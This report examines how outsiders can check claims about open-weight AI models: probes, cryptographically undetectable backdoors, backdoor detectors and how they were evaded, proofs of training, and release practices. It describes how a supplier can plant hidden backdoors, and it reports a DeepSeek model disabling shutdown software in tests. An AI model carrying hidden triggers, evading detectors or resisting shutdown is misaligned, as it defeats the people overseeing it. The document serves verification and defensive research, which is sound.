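A fine-tuning test shows how far one team got, but not whether another team could get further. Inspection might give some reason to think it couldn't. For example, if an inspector could confirm that a model never trained on virology papers, anyone who wanted the model to have that knowledge would have to add it. Whether an inspector can confirm something like this depends largely on what the supplier hands over.

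### Levels of access

In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) distinguish access to the model, information about it, and time to study it. With black-box access, evaluators can only send the model questions and read its output. Grey-box access also lets them fine-tune it and see some of its internal values. With white-box access, they can see and change everything inside it. The paper combines access, information and time into three levels, meant to match the standards in the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

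| Level | Access to the model | Information about training data |
|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, including versions without refusals | Excluded topics and sources, and the dual-use topics left in |
| AL2 | Grey-box, including fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data | The same as AL1 |
| AL3 | White-box | A detailed breakdown of the datasets and how the developer selected them |

The code treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had only about a week.

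These levels suit closed models. When a developer publishes a model's weights, everyone gets white-box access, but the developer may still reveal less about the training data than AL1 requires. More access to the model doesn't make up for the missing information, because the weights don't contain a list of the training documents.

Documents are the easiest thing for a supplier to share. An inspector can check them for contradictions, such as a supplier that says it excluded virology but lists a large virology archive among its sources. The most useful figure for judging data filtering would be an estimate of how much dangerous material got past the filter. Charnock and colleagues include this estimate in their intermediate level of disclosure about training data, but in January 2026 they knew of no leading company that had gone beyond the minimal level. At the most open level, a developer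 would let evaluators search the data under controlled conditions, so they could look up pathogen names themselves without taking a copy away.

### Probing for knowledge

An inspector with white-box access can look for knowledge that doesn't appear in the model's answers. The usual tool is a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict the right answer from the model's internal values.

Suppose an inspector has 1,000 multiple-choice questions about biology. The model reads each question with one of the possible answers attached, and the inspector records the internal values *h* at one layer, typically a few thousand numbers. The probe turns them into a score,

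score = *w* · *h* + *b*,

where *w* is a list of weights, one for each number in *h*, and *b* is a constant. The inspector adjusts *w* and *b* until right answers score higher than wrong ones on 800 of the questions, then tries the probe on the other 200. If it picks out the right answers there too, the internal values contain information about the subject, even if the model answers badly when asked.

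The 200 unseen questions are needed because a probe with thousands of adjustable weights can fit 800 answers by chance. The probe may also pick up a superficial clue, such as right answers being longer. To check for this, the inspector can repeat the procedure on a model that never learned the subject and see whether the probe does equally well.

Probes have already given false reassurance about unlearning. *The WMDP Benchmark* reports that probes found almost nothing in its unlearned model, but Tamirisa and colleagues applied the final version of the same method to another model, and fine-tuning then restored most of the score it had lost.

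Both results can be true because a probe measures the values passing through the model, not the weights that process them. If unlearning scrambles those values, a probe may detect nothing even though the later layers still hold what they learned in pretraining. A little fine-tuning can unscramble the values so that those layers can process them correctly again.

A probe can also fail because the inspector chose the wrong layer or because the information is in a form that a weighted sum can't recover. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, calls a linear probe suboptimal for a defender who could instead train a network of the same design as the suspect model. An inspector looking for suppressed knowledge would do the equivalent by fine-tuning the model itself.

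Finding something is stronger evidence, but it also needs careful interpretation. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) cites probes that could tell when a model was about to misbehave. Given one such case and one ordinary case, the probes ranked the two correctly more than 99% of the time. But researchers had built the misbehaviour into those models. Taylor and colleagues' classifiers did much worse, catching only one of the team's two sandbagging models.

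A model may also contain information that does not affect its behavior. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied language models that switch from English to French or German when their input contains a secret phrase. Some internal features detected the phrase almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch. A successful probe is therefore good evidence that a model contains information about a subject, but only fine-tuning or a better prompt can show that the model can use it.

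### Undetectable backdoors

A dishonest supplier could hide behaviour behind a backdoor, a secret input that makes the model act differently. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that no practical inspection can detect some backdoors. They studied classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. In their example, a bank pays an outside company for a model that approves or rejects loans. The company could then sell applicants small changes to their details, such as different last digits in the amount requested, that guarantee approval.

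One of their constructions works for any classifier and uses digital signatures. The supplier creates a secret key for signing messages and a public key for checking signatures. It then adds a mechanism to the model that treats part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature, and checks whether the signature is valid. The model gives its original answer unless the signature is valid, in which case the mechanism sets the answer. Nobody without the secret key can produce a valid signature, so a tester could query the model for years without finding an input on which it differs from the original.

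The proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but impractical to reverse. Most modern cryptography depends on this assumption. Someone who examines the weights might notice the checking mechanism, since it isn't hidden, but still couldn't work out an input that activates it.

The other constructions also defeat an inspector who has all the weights and the training data. The main one applies to a network with a single hidden layer, which classifies an input *x* by the sign of

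Σ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(*g*ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

An honest supplier draws the numbers *g*ᵢ and *b*ᵢ at random and uses the data only to train the weights *w*ᵢ. A dishonest one draws the *g*ᵢ from a slightly different distribution with a secret pattern. A particular small change to any input then shifts the angle in every cosine by about half a turn. Since cos(θ + π) = −cos θ, every term changes sign and so does the sum, which turns a rejected loan into an approved one.

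Distinguishing these *g*ᵢ from honestly generated random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are too hard even for quantum computers and base new encryption standards on them. The supplier only has to tamper with the random numbers, so it can run exactly the agreed training procedure on the agreed data.

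So a buyer who holds only the weights can't rely on any general procedure to certify that a network of unknown origin has no hidden behaviour. But this doesn't prove that someone could hide a backdoor this well in a large language model. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) points out that the white-box proof needs weights drawn from a known random distribution, which a pretrained model doesn't have. Other researchers have extended the idea to language models, but their cryptographic technique is still impractical.

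In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) report a further weakness in the cosine construction. People without the secret can produce stronger manipulations than the secret provides, as Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn had pointed out to them. Their own version works in networks with many layers, and even an inspector with unlimited computing power can't detect it. But the first layer must be random and stay fixed during training, and the later layers must neither stretch nor shrink differences very much. Language models aren't built this way. The backdoor also has a narrower effect, which is to let the trainer make very different inputs produce almost the same output.

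None of these backdoors gives a model knowledge of virology. If a supplier put such knowledge behind a secret signature, it would still have to be somewhere in the weights, and fine-tuning might bring it out without anyone finding the signature. The theorems don't establish whether this would work. Goldwasser and colleagues' 2022 paper shows how to rebuild any network so that ordinary fine-tuning leaves it completely unchanged. That would defeat a fine-tuning test, but the evaluators would notice that they couldn't teach the model anything.

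### Detecting and removing backdoors

Kaneko argues that a backdoor can't have cryptographic protection if the attacker installs it only by labelling training examples, as in most published attacks on language models. The model has to learn from those examples what the secret inputs have in common, so a defender with as many labelled examples could repeat the training and get a detector about as accurate as the backdoor. If the pattern were too hard to learn, the attacker's training would fail too. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, backdoors that worked could also be recovered, and an attempt to install a cryptographically hard one failed.

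This defense helps against an outsider who slips bad examples into the training data, but much less against a dishonest supplier, who can also choose the random numbers or change the weights directly. It also requires examples of inputs that activate the backdoor, which a buyer who only suspects a backdoor doesn't have.

Practical detectors don't need such examples. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) announced research towards a scanner for open-weight models. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner caught 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones. With so few clean models, the true rate of false alarms could be as high as about 21%. The scanner was less reliable on six models trained to write insecure code, whose output varies. A model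 with a hidden capability would be more like these six, since it would give a different answer to every question.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, looks for the secret phrase without running the suspect model. The method subtracts the weights of the trusted original from those of the fine-tuned copy and measures how strongly the difference acts on each word or word fragment in the vocabulary. It then compares these scores with those from several clean fine-tuned copies, because fine-tunings of the same original tend to affect many of the same words. For one model whose secret phrase was "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 candidates.

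The method found part of the phrase in all 14 ordinary backdoors on two small models. But when Khilar trained eight models to keep this measurement low, it missed all eight backdoors, which still worked perfectly. The method also needs a trusted original, so it suits a customer who has received someone else's modification of a known model. If the supplier trained the model from scratch, nobody outside the company has such an original.

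Finding the trace of a backdoor doesn't remove the backdoor. When Khilar reset every weight the method had examined, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

In some cases, a user may be able to remove a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) compares this to washing one's hands without looking for germs. For example, a program might add numbers on a clock with 100 positions but give wrong answers for a few secretly chosen pairs. To add 17 and 25, the user picks a random number, say 40, and has the program compute 17 + 40, which is 57, and 25 − 40, which is 85. The program then adds 57 and 85 to give 42. It never receives 17 and 25 as a pair, so the supplier can't have rigged it to fail on this request. Repeating this with other random numbers and taking the most common answer removes most accidental errors.

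The trick works because addition has a simple structure, and the proofs for machine learning likewise hold only when the correct answers follow certain mathematical patterns. Nobody knows of such a pattern for advice about viruses. The method also protects the user from wrong answers, whereas verifying that a dangerous capability is absent means showing that the system can't answer dangerous questions correctly.

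*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (2024) studies backdoors that must work for a randomly chosen input. With realistic limits on computing, defending against them can be easier than learning the whole task from scratch, but it is impossible for families of programs rich enough that their workings can be hidden.

### Fingerprints of files

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string, often called its fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same one. If a supplier publishes its model's fingerprint, a customer can calculate the fingerprint of a downloaded copy and compare the two. If they match and the published fingerprint is genuine, the copy is identical to the supplier's file, and any test result for that file also applies to the copy.

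A matching fingerprint doesn't show that the supplier described the original file honestly or tested it well. A model with a backdoor also has a valid fingerprint. The match doesn't verify other copies, or a model that runs on someone else's computers, where the customer can't access the file.

A mismatch is hard to interpret too. The compressed version of Kimi K3.1 Pro has a different fingerprint from the full one, and so would a version fine-tuned for hacking. The supplier can publish a fingerprint for each official version, but a fingerprint check still can't distinguish the many legitimate modifications other people make from malicious ones.

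### Proof of training

Fingerprints can also reveal whether a developer has changed its records. The developer calculates fingerprints of its training data and of checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training, and gives an inspector only the fingerprints. When the inspector later asks to see a file, the developer can't substitute another undetected, because its fingerprint wouldn't match.

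*A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft, proposes a system of this kind for agreements between rival states. Devices on the data centre's network would record fingerprints of the traffic, and inspectors would check a random sample of the underlying files in a sealed environment. Nobody has built the system yet, but its target cost is below 10% of the cost of the monitored hardware, and ideally below 1%.

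Random samples are good at exposing large violations. If 1% of the training files contain forbidden material, checking 300 at random will find at least one about 95% of the time. If only one file in 100,000 does, the same sample will find one 0.3% of the time. An inspector looking for a small collection of virology papers would need a program that searches all the data.

Even a complete search covers only the data that the developer handed over. The inspector also has to know that the released weights came from this data and nothing else. Proof-of-Learning, a 2021 method described in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs Through Backdooring* (Zhang, Pal and colleagues, 2024), addresses this by repeating parts of the training. The developer saves checkpoints along with the data and settings used between them. The inspector repeats the training from one checkpoint and sees whether the result matches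 the next.

Checking a training record by repeating part of the run puts much of the cost on the inspector. Repeating 1% of a $100 million training run would cost about $1 million if the inspector paid the same prices. Computer chips don't give exactly the same result every time, so the inspector has to accept small differences. Other researchers, and later the method's own developers, found ways to exploit this tolerance to pass off false records.

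Zero-knowledge proofs avoid both problems. They let a developer prove mathematically that it carried out a computation correctly without revealing the data, but they are extremely slow. Zhang and colleagues cite a system that takes 15 minutes per training step for a model with about 10 million weights. At that speed, the 10,000 steps of O'Brien and colleagues' fine-tuning attack would take 104 days, and their model was 690 times larger than the one in that example. Casper and colleagues say such proofs require too much computation for training runs with billions of weights and trillions of data points, and expect them to be useful for safety in niche applications at best.

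A proof of training would also have to cover the random numbers used, since Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) showed that a supplier can plant a backdoor by tampering with these alone. The buyer could supply them, or several independent parties could generate them together.

If all this became affordable, a developer could prove that it had run a named filter over all of its data and trained the released model only on what remained. That would be much better evidence of an absent capability than a published description of the filter. But the proof couldn't show what the filter had missed or what the model had inferred from the remaining text. Even if Moonshot proved that it had removed every security document from the later training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model would still be good at hacking.

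### Checking a paid-for fine-tuning with vTune

Zhang and colleagues developed vTune, a check that needs much less computation, for customers who pay a company to fine-tune a model on their data. A dishonest company could save money by returning the original model. To guard against this, the customer adds a harmless backdoor to fewer than 1% of the examples. Each altered example has an unusual phrase at the end of the question and another, called the signature, at the start of the answer.

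After the fine-tuning, the customer gives the model some questions ending in the unusual phrase and counts how often the signature appears. Suppose a model that had never trained on the data would produce the signature at most once in 100,000 tries. The chance of seeing it in at least eight out of ten answers would be about 45 × (1/100,000)⁸, or 4.5 × 10⁻³⁹. Zhang and colleagues report probabilities of around 10⁻⁴⁰ in their tests, which included GPT-4, Llama 2 and Gemma models. The check adds about 1% to the company's work. It also works when the weights are private, because the customer needs only a few answers from the model.

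vTune confirms that training on the customer's data took place. A customer who had paid for safety training could use it to catch a company that did nothing. It can't show that the training removed a capability or that the company added no other data, so by itself it supports no claim of absence.

### Tracing modified copies

A model's weights can help show which released model it came from. A fine-tuned copy usually stays close to its original, whereas two models trained separately from different random starting points have largely unrelated weights. Casper and colleagues describe statistical tests that use weights to decide whether two models were trained independently, and methods that reconstruct a family tree of models.

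A single comparison takes little computing, but comparing the 8,000 or so abliterated models on Hugging Face with one another would take about 32 million comparisons. An investigator who only wants to know whether one copy descends from any of 50 well-known models needs just 50 comparisons.

These methods have mostly dealt with copies with a single parent. They don't yet handle models made by merging several others, and they have trouble with distillation, in which someone trains a new model on an old one's outputs without copying any weights. Someone who deliberately disguises a copy's origin would also be harder to catch.

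A developer can make tracing easier by adding a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the model. Some watermarks change how software picks each word from the model's output, but anyone running an open-weight model can switch that software off. More durable ones are built into the weights, either as a faint pattern of noise or as an unusual response to a secret question. But in tests cited by Casper and colleagues, watermarks meant to identify a model's text could become undetectable after fine-tuning, merging, pruning or compression. Some marks in the weights are harder to remove, though distillation or a combination of changes can still defeat them.

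The backdoor designed by Bogdanov and colleagues could prove who trained a model, because only the trainer knows the secret and anyone can check the proof by running the model on two inputs. But the backdoor works only in their special kind of network, and someone who can change the first layer could presumably destroy it.

When tracing succeeds, the inspector learns which supplier's tests are relevant to the copy and has an original to compare it with. Subtracting one set of weights from the other shows exactly which weights changed. Nobody can yet reliably tell from those differences whether the change improved the model's French or restored its knowledge of viruses, so the inspector still has to test the copy for dangerous capabilities.

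## How much weight the supplier's word can bear

An inspector who has a model's weights still can't tell what the supplier deleted from the training data or how many unfavorable test results it withheld. The supplier knows, but it usually wants to release the model. Its claim that the model lacks a dangerous capability is stronger evidence if it would have said something different had the capability been there.

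Suppose a listener thinks a model is equally likely to have a dangerous capability or to lack it. Suppliers whose models lack it say so 95% of the time. If suppliers whose models have it would say the same thing 80% of the time, the statement raises the listener's estimate that the capability is absent only from 50% to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80), or 54%. If the risk of exposure cut that 80% to 20%, the same statement would raise the estimate to 83%. These percentages are invented, but whatever the real ones are, an assurance that every supplier gives regardless of what its model can do carries no information.

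### What the supplier knows and what it stands to gain

A developer knows what its model was trained on and whether it suppressed a capability or left it out. It often has versions that nobody else sees, such as one without refusals or one trained on unfiltered data. It also knows how many tests it ran, and could mislead readers without falsifying any numbers by publishing only the most reassuring result. Suppose a model has a dangerous capability, and each of five independent tests has a 20% chance of missing it. The chance that at least one misses it is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

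The supplier may also be honestly mistaken. A model can learn a skill nobody meant to teach it, as Kimi K3.1 Pro did with hacking, and attackers may have data that the supplier lacks. An outsider therefore has to judge the supplier's competence as well as its honesty.

Open models bring in business. Jordamøn (2026) reports in *The open-source runway* that Alibaba's Qwen models had passed a billion downloads by January 2026. Alibaba's chief executive argued that developers running the models on their own machines still needed cloud computing for larger jobs, which Alibaba sells. If a finding delays a release, the supplier immediately loses some of this business, whereas the harm from a mistaken assurance falls mostly on strangers. Casper and colleagues also note that companies have limited incentives to develop strong safeguards for open models.

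A supplier can expect to profit from overstating its assurances if the gain from the release exceeds the probability of exposure multiplied by the cost of exposure. If a release is worth $100 million and exposure would cost $300 million, a supplier motivated purely by money will be deterred only if the chance of exposure is above one in three.

The chance of exposing a supplier's false claim depends on what the claim is about. If the supplier of an open-weight model exaggerates how hard a capability is to restore, anyone can fine-tune a copy to check and publish the result. A false claim about the training data is much harder to expose. In both cases, the exposure will probably come after people have downloaded the model.

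A supplier's admissions are easier to believe than its assurances. When OpenAI reported that its fine-tuned gpt-oss beat other open models on some biology tests, it weakened its own case for release, so outsiders have little reason to suspect that it exaggerated the results.

### From a bare statement to a missing ingredient

Assurances differ in how much an outsider has to take on trust.

| Evidence behind the assurance | What an outsider still has to trust | Example |
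|---|---|---|
| A bare statement | That the supplier looked for the capability and told the truth | A claim that a model is "safe", with no results |
| The supplier's own tests of the model as supplied | The choice of tests, the effort behind them and the scores | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
| The supplier's own tests after modification | That the testers tried hard, and that attackers won't do much better | gpt-oss |
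| Outsiders' tests after modification | That the outsiders had enough skill, data and money | The attacks by Qi and colleagues on TAR |
| A missing ingredient that outsiders can confirm | That the ingredient is hard to replace | The B-1B's short weapons bay |

For an open-weight model, the evidence improves most when testing covers modified versions as well as the model as supplied, because only tests on modified versions measure what an attacker would use. It improves further when outsiders repeat the tests, since they have no stake in the release and can choose their attacks after studying the defence. Qi and colleagues broke TAR even though its developers had tested it at length.

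A supplier's own tests can be better evidence than outside tests when the outside work is poor. OpenAI's fine-tuning of gpt-oss with its best in-house methods, for example, is better evidence than a weekend's work by an outside team with one chip.

Confirming that a system lacks an ingredient for a dangerous capability doesn't guarantee safety, because the ingredient may be as easy to replace as the viral genomes missing from Evo 2's training data. For a large language model, outsiders can't yet fully confirm that an ingredient is missing, because proofs of training are still far too slow. For now, a developer can at most let evaluators search its training data and check its records.

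### What developers have disclosed

Casper and colleagues identified the ten organisations with the most Hugging Face downloads among those that had released language models in 2025, and read the documentation of each one's most downloaded model from that year. They also read the documentation of six image and video generators that earlier research had linked to deepfakes. The table shows how many of these models had documentation that mentioned each measure as a way of making the model safer, as of October 2025.

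| Measure | Language models, out of 10 | Image and video models, out of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting or filtering data for safety | 6 | 2 |
| Training the model to resist tampering | 0 | 0 |
| Testing the model after tampering | 1 | 0 |
| Releasing the model in stages | 0 | 0 |
| Tracing copies of the model | 0 | 0 |

Only gpt-oss had tampering tests. The count of six in the first row is generous, because Alibaba's Qwen3 and Google's Gemma 3 had one to three sentences on the subject, and some of the longer accounts described data used for later safety training rather than the removal of dangerous material before pretraining. Only IBM's Granite 3.3 had a dedicated section. DeepSeek-R1 and Z.AI's GLM-4.5 had nothing in any row.

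The count covers what companies reported, not how well they tested, and a company that reported no tests may still have run some. But an outsider can't credit a supplier with tests it hasn't disclosed.

The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports a later count by the research firm SemiAnalysis. It covers 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies, including Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Tencent, released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine had results by the day of launch. Results that come after launch can't influence the decision to release an open-weight model.

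The 3.6% figure may make the companies look worse than they are, because it counts a minor variant the same as a flagship model. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American companies. A narrower but more worrying finding is that no major Chinese developer had released a leading text model with public test results covering cyberattacks, biology and loss of control.

Companies have published more about their general policies. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety, found that DeepSeek, Z.AI and Alibaba Cloud had no public safety framework, according to Asia Financial's *Chinese Firms Fare Worst As Study Finds AI Majors Fail Safety Test*. Z.AI co-wrote one nine months later. But a framework only describes what a company intends to do. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel point out in *Beyond the Binary* (2025) that Meta released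 its most advanced open models without publicly assessing them against its own framework. They write that nobody can verify whether a company follows its framework, or whether the framework works, without common standards and more openness.

### Hy4, Qwen4-Max and GLM-5.3

By late 2026, Chinese developers were saying more about dangerous data and releasing models more gradually. The table shows what their announcements and the news reports about them mention.

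| Model | Removal of attack-related data | Tests after tampering | Order of release |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Security partners, then wider access, then weights in August |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Yes | Not mentioned | Weights 12 days after launch |
| Hy4 | Yes | Not mentioned | Weights 16 days after launch |
| Qwen4-Max | Yes | Not mentioned | Weights withheld |

Tencent launched Hy4 on 4 November. Sunil and Baptista's *Tencent rolls out AI model trained with limited cybersecurity data* reports that the company limited the model's security training to defensive work, such as finding and repairing software flaws, and left out material on building hacking tools, breaking into systems and probing them for weaknesses. Tencent's own security specialists found no sign that Hy4 posed "higher risks" in helping users break into software. The company also said the model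 could not meaningfully make harmful biological experiments easier.

The report uses "higher" without giving a comparison. Defensive work is also hard to separate from offensive work. Tencent's announcement mentions proof-of-concept work as part of the defensive training. A proof of concept is a short program that shows a flaw is real, and an attacker can often develop it into an exploit.

Tencent published Hy4's weights on 20 November. According to TechNode's *Tencent releases Hy4 model weights with million-token context* (2026), they came with a safety evaluation card, resources for fine-tuning, and a licence that permits modification. These resources are useful to ordinary customers, but any assurance about Hy4 therefore has to take fine-tuning into account.

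Hy4 uses 49 billion of its 770 billion weights for each token. Fine-tuning it on 300 million tokens, about the amount O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, would take

6 × (4.9 × 10¹⁰) × (3 × 10⁸) ≈ 8.8 × 10¹⁹ operations.

A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 61 hours, which would cost less than $200 at $3 an hour. The real cost would be higher, because the full model is too large for one chip and splitting it across many wastes some of their capacity. Nobody knows whether 300 million tokens would be enough to teach Hy4 the missing skills, but Tencent could easily afford to find out, even at a hundred times the price.

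An attacker might not need to modify Hy4. TechNode reported that Tencent had published a preview version of the same size on 28 August. If Tencent had not yet limited the preview's security training, the limits on the final version may have come too late to make much difference.

Alibaba made similar claims about Qwen4-Max, which it launched on 16 November. A Vietnamese news report, *Alibaba phát hành rộng rãi mô hình AI Qwen4-Max*, says the company kept security knowledge for finding and repairing flaws and left out content meant to improve attacks. Alibaba's internal tests found no evidence that the model would significantly increase users' ability to carry out dangerous tasks.

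But Alibaba did not publish the weights, so it keeps control of the model, and a wrong assurance would do less lasting damage. Without the weights, however, outsiders cannot fine-tune a copy to check the company's results.

Alibaba's decision to withhold the weights of Qwen4-Max should not be treated as an admission that the model is dangerous, because a commercial motive is at least as plausible as caution. Ding and Anderson describe the decision alongside precautions other Chinese companies took after the government proposed an export ban, but Bloomberg's *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* gives no reason for it. Jordamøn writes that Alibaba had already begun withholding the weights of its best models in September 2025, and attributes this to its goal of $100 billion in cloud revenue within five years. Stan (2026), in *Alibaba launches Qwen4-Max without open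 weights*, says that earlier Qwen flagships had open weights. Both accounts can be true if Alibaba released the weights of another flagship after September 2025 and before Qwen4-Max.

Alibaba plans to publish the weights of smaller Qwen4 models, and each of those will need its own assurance.

Z.AI, by contrast, released GLM-5.3 in stages. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, it cited dual-use risks and first let vetted security partners evaluate the model in controlled settings, then gave more people access through its own service, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. Z.AI co-wrote the framework, and its only source for this account is the company's own post on X. Ding and Anderson independently report that Z.AI carried out security reviews and warned organisations about weaknesses in their systems before it released the weights.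 Neither account gives test scores, so outsiders know the order of events but not what the partners found.

The warnings may have been the most useful part. A repaired flaw stays repaired no matter how people later modify GLM-5.3, so this protection doesn't depend on the model lacking any capability.

### What outside evaluators may see and publish

Outside evaluators need both access and freedom to publish, and they often have to give up some of one to get the other. Fangcun AI, a safety group in Beijing, had full independence but little access when it tested DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash-1017 in October 2026. It took no money or free computing from DeepSeek and used only the public service, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests*. Fangcun reported that when the model was warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the software meant to shut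 it down in 39% of tests, compared with 2% when it was told to allow the shutdown. But Fangcun cautioned that the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested.

Two American companies have offered much closer access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI described four agreements in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

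| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Six people with access similar to an employee's | Anthropic can't veto reports but can require narrow redactions |
| Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, at OpenAI | Within a scope agreed with each | They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

METR's staff are inside Anthropic because the company invited them. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators place inside banks, but those examiners have legal powers. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish, so a supplier's claim that outsiders tested its model means little unless the supplier explains the terms of the testing.

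Some redaction is reasonable, because a full report on how testers restored a dangerous capability would show others how to do it. But readers need some of the same details, such as the data, methods and hours involved, to judge how hard the restoration was. One solution is for the evaluator to publish the resources used and the resulting score without the detailed steps. The evaluator should also mark each redaction and say whether the missing text would change its conclusion.

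The agreed scope of an evaluation also limits what it can show. If the scope covers hacking but not biology, the evaluator's silence about biology is no evidence that the model is safe in that area.

Delays in publishing an evaluation report matter most for open-weight models. If a report on a closed model comes out a month late, the supplier can still change the model in response. A report on an open-weight model has to come out before the weights are released. A supplier that wants outsiders to rely on the evaluation should therefore agree in advance not to publish the weights until the report is out.

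Anyone can test an open-weight model after its release without asking for access, but doing so can carry legal risk. Casper and colleagues say that some major open-weight developers don't consistently promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith, and even hinder such testing with legal terms or technical obstacles. A supplier could easily remove the legal risk by promising not to sue, which would also make its own claims more believable.

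### What the law can do before and after release

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, exempts developers of open-source general-purpose models from some documentation duties, unless the models pose systemic risk, meaning risk serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Act presumes a model is capable enough to belong in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Article 55 requires developers of these models to evaluate them, including with adversarial tests, and to reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

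The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2026. Under Article 101, it can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The grounds include giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum fine is €300 million, which could easily exceed what it would gain by exaggerating.

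These rules are most useful before release, when the developer can still act on a bad test result. Article 93 lets the Commission ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, but no developer can recall copies that other people have downloaded. The Commission could still get the model removed from official pages and make the developer more cautious about its next release.

People who modify a model can also acquire duties. According to *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, they become the model's provider under EU rules if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines suggest testing for this by checking whether the modification took more than a third of the computing that went into the original model.

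Restoring a capability takes far less training. The attack by O'Brien and colleagues used 305 million tokens on a model trained on 550 billion. That is about 0.06% of the original training, or roughly one six-hundredth of the suggested threshold. The threshold may suit companies that build products on open models, but it would miss nearly everyone who restores a dangerous capability with so little training, and a criminal group also wouldn't register as a provider.

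California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, prohibits developers of frontier models from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. Each fine would be less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue, so bad publicity may deter false statements more than the fine does.

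The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so it punishes lies and carelessness but not honest mistakes. If testing after modification becomes normal practice, a developer that skips it may find it harder to argue that its assurance was reasonable.

SB 53 also covers fewer models than the EU's rules on systemic risk, because it applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Hy4 has 49 billion weights active for each token, so it would have needed about 340 trillion training tokens to reach that level. Large models usually train on tens of trillions, so Tencent's claims about Hy4 probably fall outside SB 53. Hy4 would have reached the EU's threshold at about 34 trillion tokens, and it may or may not have trained on that many.

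China's Ministry of Commerce proposed export controls in October 2026. Ding and Anderson write that the draft would ban the export of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure or government networks, or threaten military targets. Language models that the government considers "world-leading" could also face limits on deployment abroad.

A ban of this kind could keep a dangerous model's weights from being published. Once the weights are abroad, China can punish the company and block its next model, but it has no power over the copies. The ban's effect on open weights will depend on whether "capable" includes what a foreign user could achieve by fine-tuning.

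The ban would also give developers a reason to find as little dangerous capability as possible. A company that needs a low hacking score to export its model can get one by removing the capability or by testing half-heartedly. Unless the ministry tests models itself or relies on evaluators the developer didn't choose, the ban may make suppliers' assurances more common and less informative.

Licences do little to fill these gaps. Özcan and colleagues mention reports that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, although the models' licence explicitly prohibited it.

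### Making a weak assurance usable

Most suppliers will keep offering assurances based on their own tests, and people will have to decide when to rely on them. A weak assurance can be enough for a decision that is easy to reverse. Publishing a model's weights is not easy to reverse, so a supplier with a weak assurance should leave that step until last.

*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* sorts models into three zones by risk. In the green zone, the developer can publish the weights because the risk is acceptable even if people strip the model's safeguards or fine-tune it for harm. In the yellow zone, it should release the model gradually or only to certain users. In the red zone, it suspends the release. A supplier that has never tested a modified version of its model can't show that the model belongs in the green zone.

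In a staged release, the developer might first give access to a few trusted testers, then offer the model on its own servers, and then let customers fine-tune it there. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer using this last stage to learn about misuse would usually not want to block harmful training data, because it needs to see what people would do with open weights. If customers restore the missing capability within a week, the developer can still decide not to release the weights.

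Staged release has limits because a patient attacker can wait for the weights, so a trial without misuse doesn't prove that nobody has bad intentions. The stages also have to be long enough to learn something. Moonshot and Tencent published their weights 12 and 16 calendar days after launch, well short of the 20 working days in the EU's code of practice. Outside testers may have had earlier access, but any who started on launch day would have run out of time before the weights were published.

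A developer can also stop short of full release by publishing most of a model and keeping some layers on its own computers. Casper and colleagues warn that attackers can easily reconstruct small missing parts, and that nobody knows how the difficulty grows with the size of the model. The constant exchange between the two parts also slows the model down.

Even after a careful release, an assurance weakens as fine-tuning gets cheaper. Suppose restoring a capability costs *C* today, the cost halves every *h* months, and the supplier considers its assurance void once the cost falls below *L*. The assurance then lasts for

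*h* × log₂(*C* / *L*) months.

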